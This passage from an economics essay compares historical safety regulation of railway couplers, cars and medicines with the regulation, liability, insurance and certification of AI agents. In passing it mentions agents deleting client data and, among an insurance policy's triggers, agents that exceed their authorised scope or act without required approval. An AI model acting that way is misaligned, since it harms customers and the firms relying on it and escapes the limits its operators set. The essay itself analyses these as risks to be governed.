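Suppose c is $25, roughly the lobbyists' estimate per car, and b is $100, an invented figure. Fitting the coupler to a car then saves its owner money only if more than 25% of all cars have it. If 10% have it, the owner spends $25 to save $10. If every railway converted, each would gain $75 per car. A railway that paid the full cost of every crushed hand would have a larger b and a lower threshold, but it might still do best to wait for the others to convert.

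Agreement on a design did not solve this. By 1887 inventors had patented more than 4,000 couplers. That year the association of managers who oversaw the railways' cars recommended Janney's type, and in 1888 the patent's owners let other manufacturers make compatible couplers without a fee. Still, fewer than a tenth of the country's nearly one million freight cars had safety couplers that year. Invention & Technology describes everyone in the industry as waiting for everyone else.

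The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 gave US railways until 1898 to fit automatic couplers and continuous brakes. It also raised their expected liability, because a worker hurt by an unequipped car could no longer lose the case for having accepted the risk. About a quarter of the equipment had automatic couplers when the act passed, and 68% of cars had them by mid-1898. The railways missed the deadline, and regulators extended it twice, finally to August 1900.

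Aldrich's figures are deaths per thousand trainmen, the workers who ran the trains and handled the cars. The row for other causes is the total minus deaths from coupling and braking.

| Cause of death | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling, United States | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Braking, United States | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| Other causes, United States | 3.54 | 2.81 | 4.54 |
| All causes, United States | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |
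| Coupling, Britain | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

Coupling deaths fell by 55% in the United States and by 21% in Britain, which kept its hand-operated freight couplers. Automatic couplers probably explain much of the difference after 1895. They explain less of the earlier fall, because with a quarter of cars fitted, only about one random pair in sixteen would have had two automatic couplers. The economy was weak in 1895, and Aldrich notes that railway work generally became more dangerous in booms, when firms hired many new workers and ran equipment to the limit. That may be why deaths from other causes rose sharply by 1901 and offset part of the gain.

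The act's share of the credit is also uncertain because the new equipment made railways more productive, and they had begun to install it around 1888. Some would have converted without a law. But the first five years of voluntary adoption had covered only about 15% of the fleet, and the next five covered more than 40%. New technologies often spread slowly and then quickly, so the law may not explain all of the acceleration. With the law in place, though, each railway could be sure that the others would have to convert too.

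Later laws left the choice of precautions to employers and raised the price of an injury. A federal act of 1908 made it easier for railway workers to win claims, and the cost of a death rose from about $200 to $2,000. Between 1911 and 1921, 44 states required employers to compensate injured workers regardless of fault. Aldrich credits these laws with starting the long decline in work accidents. Large firms set up safety departments and put guards on machines. Small firms improved less, which Aldrich attributes to insurance premiums that were nearly the same however many workers a firm injured. A small firm therefore saved almost nothing by preventing an injury, even though compensation made injuries expensive for small firms as a group.

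### Cars and the Pinto memo

Car crashes harmed drivers, passengers and pedestrians, and for a long time carmakers paid for very little of that harm. As late as 1966, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer didn't have to design a car to protect people in a collision, because collisions weren't part of a car's intended use. Another federal appeals court rejected that view in 1968.

In 1966 Congress let the federal government set safety standards for new cars, through a new agency later called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The first ones included standards for seat belts, windscreens, and steering columns that collapse in a crash.

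The best-known story about carmakers and safety costs concerns the Ford Pinto, a small car launched in 1970. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) made the danger famous. In the legend that followed, Ford calculated that paying burn victims would cost $49.5 million and repairing the Pinto would cost $137 million, so it left the cars unrepaired.

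The figures come from a real Ford memo, which Mother Jones (1977) also printed.

| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cars and light trucks modified | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

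Ford's staff prepared the memo in 1973 for NHTSA, as part of the company's objection to a proposed fuel-system standard. It analyzed fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and covered 11 million cars, roughly the number all manufacturers together sold in the United States in a year. The $200,000 for a death came from NHTSA's own work, which estimated the cost to society and did not include Ford's expected payments to victims. "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991), by the law professor Gary Schwartz, sets out these facts.

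Ford had therefore compared the cost of the change with the social cost of the fires, D, rather than with the fires' cost to Ford, F, as the legend has it. The memo's weakness is the low value it put on a life. If it had valued a life at about $690,000 or more and kept its other figures, the change would have been worth making. That is roughly $5 million in today's money, and the US Department of Transportation now uses more than $13 million. A cost–benefit test can count everyone's losses and still approve a dangerous product if it puts too low a value on some of them.

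Schwartz still found good evidence that Ford had considered inexpensive improvements to the Pinto's fuel system and rejected them to save money. The law didn't require those improvements. NHTSA had proposed a rear-impact test in January 1969, to take effect the next year, but no such standard applied until the 1977 models. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a boy burned in a Pinto, and the judge cut the award to $3.5 million. Ford recalled 1.5 million cars that same year. It also faced a criminal trial in Indiana, where a jury acquitted it. The law professor Richard Epstein wrote in 1980 that there was so much hostile publicity that Ford had the case moved some fifty miles.

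Mother Jones had estimated at least 500 deaths, while NHTSA's investigation identified 27 in rear-end Pinto crashes with fire. Schwartz concluded that the Pinto was about as safe overall as other small cars of its time but worse than average in this kind of crash.

### Did drivers cancel out the safety gains?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued in "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation" that the new standards had not reduced road deaths. He reasoned that drivers who are less likely to die in a crash have less reason to avoid one, so some drive faster or less carefully. Total deaths equal the number of crashes times the deaths per crash, so if safety equipment cuts deaths per crash by 20%, a 25% rise in crashes cancels the benefit (0.8 × 1.25 = 1).

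Peltzman fitted a statistical model to road deaths from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, speed, alcohol and the share of young drivers. He then compared its projection for 1972 with the actual deaths. Total deaths were about as high as the model predicted they would be without regulation, but fewer people inside cars and more pedestrians had died than predicted. If that was right, the standards had moved harm from people who bought the safety equipment to others.

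Later work mostly found a much smaller offset. John Graham and Steven Garber showed in 1984 that Peltzman's result depended on the form of the model, and that reasonable alternatives implied many lives were saved. In the same year Robert Crandall and Graham found some sign of extra danger to pedestrians and cyclists, but a much larger benefit to people in cars. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied states' compulsory seat-belt laws, which took effect at different times and so allow a better comparison. They found that the laws saved lives, though fewer than officials had forecast, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers became more careless.

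NHTSA itself estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved about 614,000 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. The estimate holds the number and severity of crashes fixed, so it can't rule out Peltzman's effect, in which drivers respond to safer cars by taking more risks. It also doesn't isolate the effect of regulation, because some manufacturers would have fitted the equipment without a rule.

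The raw death rates can be explained in more than one way. Figures that Langlois and colleagues reprint from the National Safety Council show 18.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles in 1923–27, 6.0 in 1957, 5.5 in 1967, 3.4 in 1977 and 2.6 in 1987. The rate fell by about 3.6% a year over the twenty years after 1967, about as fast as between the 1920s and 1957, but it had barely moved in the decade just before regulation. The sharpest fall came in the decade after 1967, which also included a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour and two years of very expensive petrol. There is strong evidence that belts and stronger cars protect people in crashes, but weaker evidence on how much of the long decline the 1966 act caused.

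### Medicines

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. The company had checked the product's flavour, appearance and smell but had not tested whether it was toxic, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. Massengill paid a fine of about $26,000, or about $250 per death, not counting any private settlements.

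The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a company to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA didn't object within a set period, normally 60 days, the company could go ahead.

Thalidomide, which the German company Grünenthal began selling as a sedative in 1957, tested that system. Many women took it for morning sickness, and it caused severe limb defects and other damage in about 10,000 children worldwide. The children had not chosen the risk, and neither doctors nor patients could see the danger in time. In the United States, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey kept asking for better evidence of safety, and the drug never went on sale. But the company that hoped to sell it there had given samples to more than a thousand doctors for what it called research, and at least 17 affected children were born.

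Congress responded with the drug amendments of 1962, which required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug worked. The FDA now had to approve each drug, so a drug could no longer go on sale just because the agency had not objected. The FDA also gained more control over trials on patients. The requirement to prove effectiveness would have done little to prevent the thalidomide disaster. The safety rule of 1938 had already kept thalidomide off the American market, and some American patients received it only because trials were loosely controlled.

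In 1973, Peltzman examined the cost of the amendments. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before 1962 and about 16 a year afterwards. A model based on the size of the drug market predicted that introductions would have stayed near the old level without the amendments. Peltzman estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients and subtracted what patients saved by not buying useless ones. He concluded that the amendments cost consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

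One reply was that new drugs were becoming harder to find everywhere. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. Between the early 1960s and 1970, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American number would have fallen threefold anyway, American regulation was responsible for the remaining factor of two, which is still large but much less than the whole fall.

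The other reply is that Peltzman may have overvalued what patients lost. He judged a drug's worth largely from its sales, reasoning that doctors would stop prescribing drugs that didn't work. A later FDA review gives reason to doubt this. Outside experts assessed the drugs the agency had cleared for safety between 1938 and 1962, and the FDA found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective for their claimed uses. Many had been on sale for years. If doctors couldn't tell, sales are a poor measure of benefit, and Peltzman overstated the loss by an amount nobody can calculate from his data. But he was right to count the loss, because accident statistics leave out patients who die for lack of a drug that was never developed.

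### How far the comparison goes

The table brings the four cases together.

| | Boilers | Couplers | Cars | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bore the harm | Passengers and crew | Brakemen | Occupants and other road users | Patients and unborn children |
| What the firm paid before the rule | A boat, and few claims | About $200 per death | Very little for unsafe design | A $26,000 fine for over 100 deaths |
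| Rule | Pressure tests and licences, 1852 | Automatic couplers and brakes, 1893 | Federal design standards from 1966 | Proof of safety, 1938; proof of effect, 1962 |
| Harm afterwards | Explosions per person-mile fell 72% | Coupling deaths per worker fell 55%, 1889–1901 | Deaths per mile halved in 20 years | Many ineffective drugs withdrawn |
| Known costs | Inspection fees and a failed device | $25–30 million, by the industry's estimate | Dearer cars, perhaps riskier driving | Fewer and later new drugs |
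| Main dispute | How much new pumps and gauges did | How many railways would have converted anyway | Whether drivers offset the gains | How much useful innovation was lost |

In every case, firms had been paying for only a small part of the harm before the rules came in. Visible, countable accidents also helped bring about the rules. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, published its first accident statistics in 1889–90, and Aldrich thinks they helped the campaign for couplers. Nobody publishes comparable figures for AI agents, and a wrongly refused refund may go unnoticed, unlike a boiler explosion. Agents are more like medicines in this respect, because the harm may show up only when somebody compares many cases. The 3/n rule limits what a drug trial can rule out, as it does for tests of agents.

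A medicine stays the same after approval, and a boiler changes only through wear, which is why a yearly boiler test was useful. An agent's model, tools and tasks can change within months of a test. Peltzman argued that drivers take more risks in safer cars. Similarly, a firm that trusts its agent more after a successful test may check it less.

The pressure test has no good equivalent for AI agents either. A boiler that holds one and a half times its working pressure has a margin of safety at normal pressure, because stress on the metal rises with pressure in a way engineers understand. An agent that succeeds at very hard tasks may still fail at an easy one with unusual wording, so testers can't infer from hard tests that it will be safe on easier tasks.

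Other differences favour software. The railways took more than a decade to refit about a million freight cars, while a developer can correct every copy of an agent in a day. A firm can also keep a full record of what its agent did and run the same task again. Inspectors could do neither with an exploded boiler. But agents may face the same coordination problem as the railway coupler. If firms gave their agents a digital identity that showed who was responsible for them, a retailer would gain little from adopting it until banks, suppliers and other shops could read it.

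## When an outside standard is needed, and what form it should take

A government can wait until a firm does harm and then make it pay, or it can tell the firm in advance how to behave. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation:

- whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk
- whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might do
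- whether its victims would sue
- how much each approach costs to run

Liability works best when firms understand their own risks, can pay for the harm and expect victims to sue. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell gives the example of someone chopping down a tree near a neighbour's garage. A regulator could not know how likely that tree is to hit that garage. Regulators need less local knowledge when a danger is obvious, as with explosives in a tunnel, and they sometimes have expertise that firms lack. Liability also tends to cost less to run, because courts act only after somebody is harmed, while inspectors must check careful firms too.

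These considerations conflict in the refund example. The retailer knows far more about its refunds than a regulator could, but it expects to pay for only 2.5% of the harm its errors do to other people, so it has little reason to use that knowledge.

### Combining a minimum standard with liability

Shavell's model shows why it is often best to use both liability and regulation. Firms differ in h, the harm an accident would do. Each firm knows its own h, while the regulator knows only how h varies across firms. The best level of spending on care, x, minimises x + p(x)h, where p(x) is the chance of an accident. Firms whose accidents would do more harm should therefore spend more on care.

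A regulator who can't tell firms apart has to set one standard for all of them. The best single standard is the level of care that suits a firm with average h, which is too much for the safest firms and too little for the most dangerous. Under liability alone, a firm with assets y whose victims sue with probability q minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y).

More dangerous firms now spend more, at least until h exceeds their assets, but they all spend too little if q is below 1.

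When firms face both a standard and liability, each spends what the standard requires, or more if its own liability makes that worthwhile. The regulator can then set a lower standard, because the more dangerous firms will exceed it anyway, and a lower standard wastes less of the safer firms' money.

In Shavell's numerical example, the harm h is equally likely to be any thousand-dollar amount from $10,000 to $100,000, and the figures fit an accident probability of e^(−x/10), where x is spending on care. The best spending on care ranges from about $69 for the safest firm to $92 for the most dangerous. A regulator working alone would require $86.12.

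| Firms' assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better of the two used alone | Best standard when combined with liability | Firms that the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those with h below about $13,000 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those with h below about $31,000 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

In the last row, liability is so weak that even the most dangerous firm would not spend more than the standard requires, so adding liability to the standard changes nothing. The retailer's liability is even weaker. If firms in this example paid for only 2.5% of the harm, the most dangerous would spend about $55.

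In Shavell's model, a minimum standard is useful even when the regulator knows little, provided liability can lead firms to take more care than the standard requires. This answers a common objection to regulating AI, that regulators know too little about it. Regulators may also know something that firms don't. Shavell adds to the example a component of harm that only the regulator can see, and that firms expect to be $10,000. With the first row's assets and lawsuits, the best combined standard is $70 if the true figure is $10,000, $81 if it is $20,000, and no standard at all if it is zero. An authority that collects reports from hundreds of firms might similarly learn of a data-deleting fault that most users of an agent will not see for years.

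### Testing three agents

The case for an outside standard for AI agents is also stronger when the harm falls on outsiders, who can't protect themselves by shopping elsewhere. Pressure from rivals is another reason for a standard. A retailer that waits for a safe agent may lose customers to a cheaper shop, and a standard that binds both shops removes that disadvantage.

The need for an outside standard also depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would scramble a hospital's records. If the hospital can restore them from a backup for $50,000, the expected cost of discovering the fault through use is $5,000. If it has no backup and patients would suffer $5 million of harm, the expected cost is $500,000. A month's trial that saved $100,000 would be worthwhile only with the backup. Liability doesn't solve this problem, because a payment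 made after the harm doesn't restore a patient's health.

The table applies all seven considerations to an agent that drafts internal notes, one that issues refunds, and one that can change records or settings in medical or infrastructure systems.

| | Internal notes | Refunds | Medical or infrastructure systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk best | The firm | The firm, if it looks | Split between operator, developer and regulator |
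| Can the firm pay? | Yes | Usually | Perhaps not after a disaster |
| Would victims sue? | There are few victims | Rarely | Sometimes, but the cause may be hard to prove |
| Cost of regulating, compared with the harm | High | Moderate | Low |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly the firm | Customers | Patients and the public |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes | Usually, if somebody notices | Often not |
| Does rivalry make waiting costly? | Yes, but few outsiders suffer | Yes | It varies |

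The notes agent needs no special rule. If it gets a meeting's date wrong, the firm bears nearly all the harm, so break-even and safe reliability are almost the same. That changes if a manager uses the notes to decide whom to dismiss.

The refund agent needs some outside pressure, which could come from an auditor checking a random sample of decisions rather than from approval before use. If 1,000 checks cost $30 each and the retailer handles 120,000 requests a year, the audit costs 25 cents per request. In the earlier figures, an agent with 90% reliability causes a combined loss of $164.50 per request, so the audit would be well worth its cost if it kept such an agent out of use. With 1,000 checks, the auditor could measure 98% reliability to within about one percentage point, which is enough to distinguish it from 90% but not from 98.5%.

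The case for a standard that applies before use is strongest for the agent with write access, because the harm may be irreversible and larger than the operator's assets, and the people at risk have little say in whether the agent is deployed. Where the operator can prevent the harm with a backup or a locked setting, a regulator can require that safeguard without knowing much about the model.

### Why one reliability figure fails

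A legislator might want to require 98% reliability from every agent, since that is about the safe level in the refund example. Suppose instead that an average error does only $20 of harm to others, with the same $50 of rework and $20 saving. D is then $70, and safe reliability is

0.99 − 20/70, or about 70.4%.

The 98% rule would block an agent with 90% reliability even though society would gain $13.70 each time a firm used it. The same rule is far too lenient when errors do more harm.

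| Harm to others per error | Safe reliability | Net gain per task at 90% | Net gain per task at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 70.43% | $13.70 | $19.30 |
| $2,000 | 98.02% | −$164.50 | −$0.50 |
| $200,000 | 98.99% | −$17,984.50 | −$1,980.50 |

Setting a different figure for each use would help, but the regulator would then need to estimate each use's saving, harm and human error rate. An average can also hide rare disasters, as it did for the agent that sometimes deleted clients' data.

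Firms can also choose what to count. If a refund takes six independent and equally difficult steps, an agent that gets 90% of refunds right gets about 98.3% of the steps right. A retailer that reports steps instead of refunds would pass the 98% test.

### What each instrument changes

Regulators have other tools, and most of them work on a different part of the formulas.

| Instrument | What it changes | What the authority must measure | How firms can game it |
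|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum performance | Puts a floor under r | Success on realistic tasks and the severity of failures | Test on easy cases, or count steps |
| Required review | Raises r and the agent's cost, c_A | How many errors reviewers catch | Approve everything unread |
| Limits on permissions | Lower D, and with it safe reliability | What the software lets the agent do | Split one large action into many small ones |
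| Licensing | Raises c_A, and raises F if errors can cost the firm its licence | Competence before use and conduct afterwards | Move the work to an unlicensed affiliate |
| Incident reporting | Raises F through claims and lost custom | Whether firms report what happens | Avoid looking for errors |
| Stronger liability | Raises F | The harm and its cause in each case | Hold few assets, or block claims by contract |
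| Compulsory insurance | Makes the firm pay in advance for liability beyond its assets | Whether the cover is adequate | Buy a policy with wide exclusions |

Limits on permissions require the least work from a regulator. Suppose a rule lets the refund agent approve claims but requires a person to confirm every refusal. If this cuts the harm to others from $2,000 per error to $200 and adds $4 to the agent's cost, D falls to $250 and the saving to $16. Safe reliability drops to 92.6%. An agent with 90% reliability still falls short, but the combined loss shrinks from $164.50 per request to $6.50. The regulator only has to check that the software can't refuse a claim without a person's confirmation.

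That person may approve every refusal without reading it, so a rule that requires review needs a way to test the reviewers. Airport-security agencies insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. An auditor could put known errors into the refund queue and count how many the staff catch.

To deter a firm from breaking the rule, the expected penalty has to exceed what the firm gains by breaking it. At 90% reliability, the retailer makes $11 more per request than it would with human staff, or $1.32 million a year on 120,000 requests. If inspectors have a one-in-ten chance of catching it each year and the only penalty is a fine, the fine must exceed $13.2 million. A small retailer couldn't pay that, so an order to stop using the agent may be a more credible threat.

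Incident reports help a regulator find dangers that one firm can't see, but a report that stays in a government database doesn't help the customer. If the retailer also had to tell every customer it had wronged, its break-even reliability would rise to the 86% calculated earlier. But the retailer can't report errors it hasn't looked for.

Noema published an argument for strengthening liability with punitive damages, on the grounds that some AI disasters would cause more damage than a company or its insurer could pay for. They could not pay punitive damages after such a disaster either, so the threat of punitive damages could affect the company's behaviour only if courts imposed them earlier, in smaller cases where the same carelessness had risked something much worse.

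One objection to licensing is that it favours large, established firms. A licence that costs $500,000 a year adds about 4 cents per request for a retailer with 12 million requests a year, but about $42 for one with 12,000, which is more than twice what the agent saves per request. Steamboat owners supported licensing engineers, which suggests that established firms sometimes like such rules. A regulator can reduce the problem by certifying an agent once for all its users, or by exempting agents with few permissions. Liability adds less of this fixed cost, because a firm that does no harm pays no damages.

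### When compulsory insurance improves care

Compulsory insurance addresses the problem of firms that can't pay for all the harm they might do. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person would pay only $1,000 on average. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000, which makes the activity less attractive.

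Insurance's effect on care depends on whether the insurer can observe precautions and price them. If it can, reducing the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point cuts the premium by $500, compared with a saving of $100 in expected liability without insurance. If it can't observe precautions, cover makes people less careful because somebody else pays for the harm. Paying the premium can also make people less careful because it leaves them with less to lose. A person with $200,000 who pays $30,000 for cover has only $170,000 left.

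Shavell concludes that when insurers can't observe care, it may be better to require people to hold a minimum amount of assets. But this excludes some people who should take part. In one of his examples, an activity has a 10% chance of causing an accident that does 100 units of harm, so only people who would gain more than 10 units from it should take part. Requiring 50 units of assets deters people who would gain 5, but it also excludes anyone who would gain 15 and owns less than 50. Compulsory insurance would admit anyone who could afford a premium of 10. Shavell notes that firms can more easily afford premiums if they can borrow against future profits.

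The agent that deletes $200,000 of data once in 2,000 tasks is a good candidate for compulsory insurance. A firm with $30,000 in assets expected to pay $15 per task if every victim sued, so it gained by using an agent that saved $20 per task. With full insurance, the premium would be $100 per task, and the firm would not use the agent. A backup that limits the loss to $50,000 would cut the premium to $25, but only if the insurer can verify that the backup exists and that the agent can't reach it.

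Requiring insurance does not make a firm pay for harm to victims who never sue. If only one in twenty victims brought a claim, the insurer would charge about $5 per task, and the firm would use the agent. The refund retailer's low liability also comes mostly from claims that are never brought, not from a lack of money, so making it buy insurance would hardly change its break-even reliability.

Shavell also finds that insurance requirements tend to be undesirable when a firm harms only its own customers, since customers take the risk into account when they buy. That reasoning depends on customers knowing the risk, and few shoppers know a retailer's refund error rate.

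*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurers may struggle to reward individual developers of the most capable AI models for being careful. But even crude premiums could make developers take account of future disasters when they decide how much to deploy. The paper adds that a government agency would struggle with the same lack of knowledge as insurers, because most of the expertise is in the industry.

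Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are more sceptical. They found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced security requirements inconsistently, and reimbursed ransoms that arguably financed more attacks, according to a summary of their work in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. Boiler insurers did better partly because their inspectors could examine the boiler.

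### Exclusions and silent cover

Many existing business policies cover AI losses only because their writers didn't think to mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say they think silent cover accounts for the vast majority of insurers' exposure to agents. Nearly half of the underwriters in a survey at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, believed their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and certification and so would gain from a larger market.

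Silent cover can widen the gap between break-even and safe reliability. If the retailer's premium doesn't depend on how it uses AI, the insurer bears the $50 of expected liability per error. F then falls to the $50 of rework, which lowers break-even reliability from 79% to 59%.

Insurers have begun to withdraw this cover. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for US insurers, has issued three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports how the office's parent company describes them. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third removes injury and damage from the cover for products and completed work.

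According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of requests. An insurer that files for an exclusion may not use it, and AIG has said it has no current plans to. W. R. Berkley's version would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer might lose cover because of an accusation that proves false.

CSIS fears that exclusions will slow AI adoption. Some slowing could be useful, because a solvent firm that loses silent cover has to bear its own expected liability again. But a firm with few assets may carry on anyway, leaving its victims with no insurer to pay them. CSIS also cites the insurance-law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who are more optimistic. They say existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated AI insurance market to develop.

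Insurance against AI failures is harder to provide when many firms use the same models. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and has less than a 1-in-500 chance of paying more than $20 million. If all the losses come from one shared fault, it has a 1% chance each year of paying $1 billion and otherwise pays nothing. The expected payout is still $10 million, but the insurer needs far more capital. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude failures of upstream model providers for now, which leaves deployers with one of the largest risks.

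Deployers can't easily pass that risk back to developers either. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability to a customer at the fees that customer paid in the previous twelve months, and that other developers offer comparable terms. A retailer that paid $100,000 for the year could recover at most that amount, however much its agent's fault cost. Promises to cover intellectual-property claims against customers are a notable exception.

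### Policies and certificates for agents

Some insurers now cover AI explicitly. Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, pays when a system's performance falls below an agreed level. Armilla offers coverage of up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50 million.

Cowbell, an American cyber insurer, will sell a policy for businesses that use agents from 1 January 2027. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) gives the company's outline of the terms. An "AI Incident" triggers the cover. Examples include an agent that exceeds its authorised scope, acts without required approval, exposes data or produces unsafe output. For the business's own losses, the policy may pay for:

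- investigating and containing the incident
- correcting output and notifying people who received it
- money lost through manipulated or unapproved transactions
- usage charges from an agent stuck in a loop, or from stolen credentials

The policy may also cover claims over discrimination, copyright or trademark infringement, injury and property damage, as well as some regulatory penalties and consumer redress. The announced list doesn't include an ordinary claim over a wrongly refused refund, so coverage for one will depend on the policy's exact wording.

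Insurance for a firm's own losses can make the firm less careful. If a policy with a flat premium paid $40 of the retailer's $100 cost per error, F would fall to $60, and the retailer would accept an agent with about 66% reliability once it had paid the premium. An insurer can limit this effect by leaving the customer to cover part of each loss, inspecting the customer's controls, or charging more for riskier agents. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring how much agency a system has, linking premiums to that level, and having regulators require a minimum amount of insurance. Firms would then pay lower premiums if they limited an agent's permissions.

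Certification is meant to give insurers something to inspect. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC planned to offer a standard, audits and liability cover together. Under its standard, AIUC-1, auditors try to make an agent fail and also review how the company runs it. The British standards body BSI does the review, which covers the company's governance, policies, processes and operational controls, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. CSIS reports that AIUC insures only certified companies and requires outside evaluations every quarter. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs became a named policyholder in February 2026.

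According to Catalini and colleagues, the tests of ElevenLabs' agents gave third-party insurers the evidence they needed to cover rare, severe losses. A quarterly evaluation has a good chance of finding common weaknesses and can keep up with changes to the model, but it would need about 30,000 relevant trials to show that a disaster happens less than once in 10,000 tasks. A certifier also has a conflict of interest if it earns fees from the companies it certifies while other insurers bear the losses. A certifier that pays claims itself has a stronger reason to be strict.

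Some states want to give certificates legal force. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that lets the state license up to five independent verification organisations in a voluntary pilot from July 2027. Verification would carry some weight as evidence in court. An Ohio bill, still in committee in August, goes much further. Courts would presume that a verified company isn't liable for harms in the verified category, unless the victim had clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as concealing a known risk. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this approach, sponsored the CSIS paper that recommends it.

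The Ohio version would weaken the combination that Shavell recommends. His minimum standard can be low because firms that meet it remain liable for harm. If meeting the standard removes most of that liability, a verified firm has little reason to exceed it, and the standard has to be as strict as it would be under regulation alone. Connecticut's version preserves more of the incentive to exceed the standard.

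### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which include safety components in products such as medical devices, and systems for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and operating water or electricity supplies. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The developer must state the accuracy level in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't set a single number, which avoids the problem with a uniform 98% rule but leaves open what "appropriate" means.

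European standards bodies are supposed to answer that with harmonised standards. Once the European Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a developer that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline, and the Commission cited the missing standards as a main reason for proposing a delay.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. CSIS notes that the amendment took effect six days before the duties were due to start. It also eased compliance for smaller companies, which partly answers the objection about incumbents.

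Deployers of high-risk systems will themselves have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. A deployer can also acquire the developer's duties if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk.

A retailer's refund agent isn't on the high-risk list. It's less clear whether the agent with write access is, because the Act classifies systems mainly by purpose, while the harm an agent can do depends heavily on its permissions. An agent whose stated job is to tidy patient records might count as administrative even if it could delete an allergy warning.

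### American state laws and pre-emption

Recent American state laws focus on developers of the most capable models. An Illinois law from July 2026 gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois and New York also require third-party audits, but CSIS notes that neither state licenses the auditors or sets standards for their independence. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report risks and safeguards, but Schwarcz and Wolff note that it caps financial penalties at $1 million, which is small compared with the cost of delaying a major model.

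Two other state laws cover deployers, though neither was written to address refunds. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers. In 2024, Colorado's legislature passed broader duties for deployers whose systems make important decisions about people in areas such as hiring and lending, and it has fought over those duties since.

Congress could override, or pre-empt, state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't repeal them. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft bill that includes federal incident reporting. A federal law could spare companies the expense of following fifty sets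 of rules. But if it pre-empted state liability law without replacing it, F would fall and the gap between break-even and safe reliability would widen.

### The Paris Call and what binds an ordinary deployer

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreed on 9 November 2026, also focuses on developers (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Developers of the most capable models, called frontier models, commit to disclosing known risks, supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate", and building ways to shut down models within their control. Governments, researchers and developers promise to share information about serious incidents.

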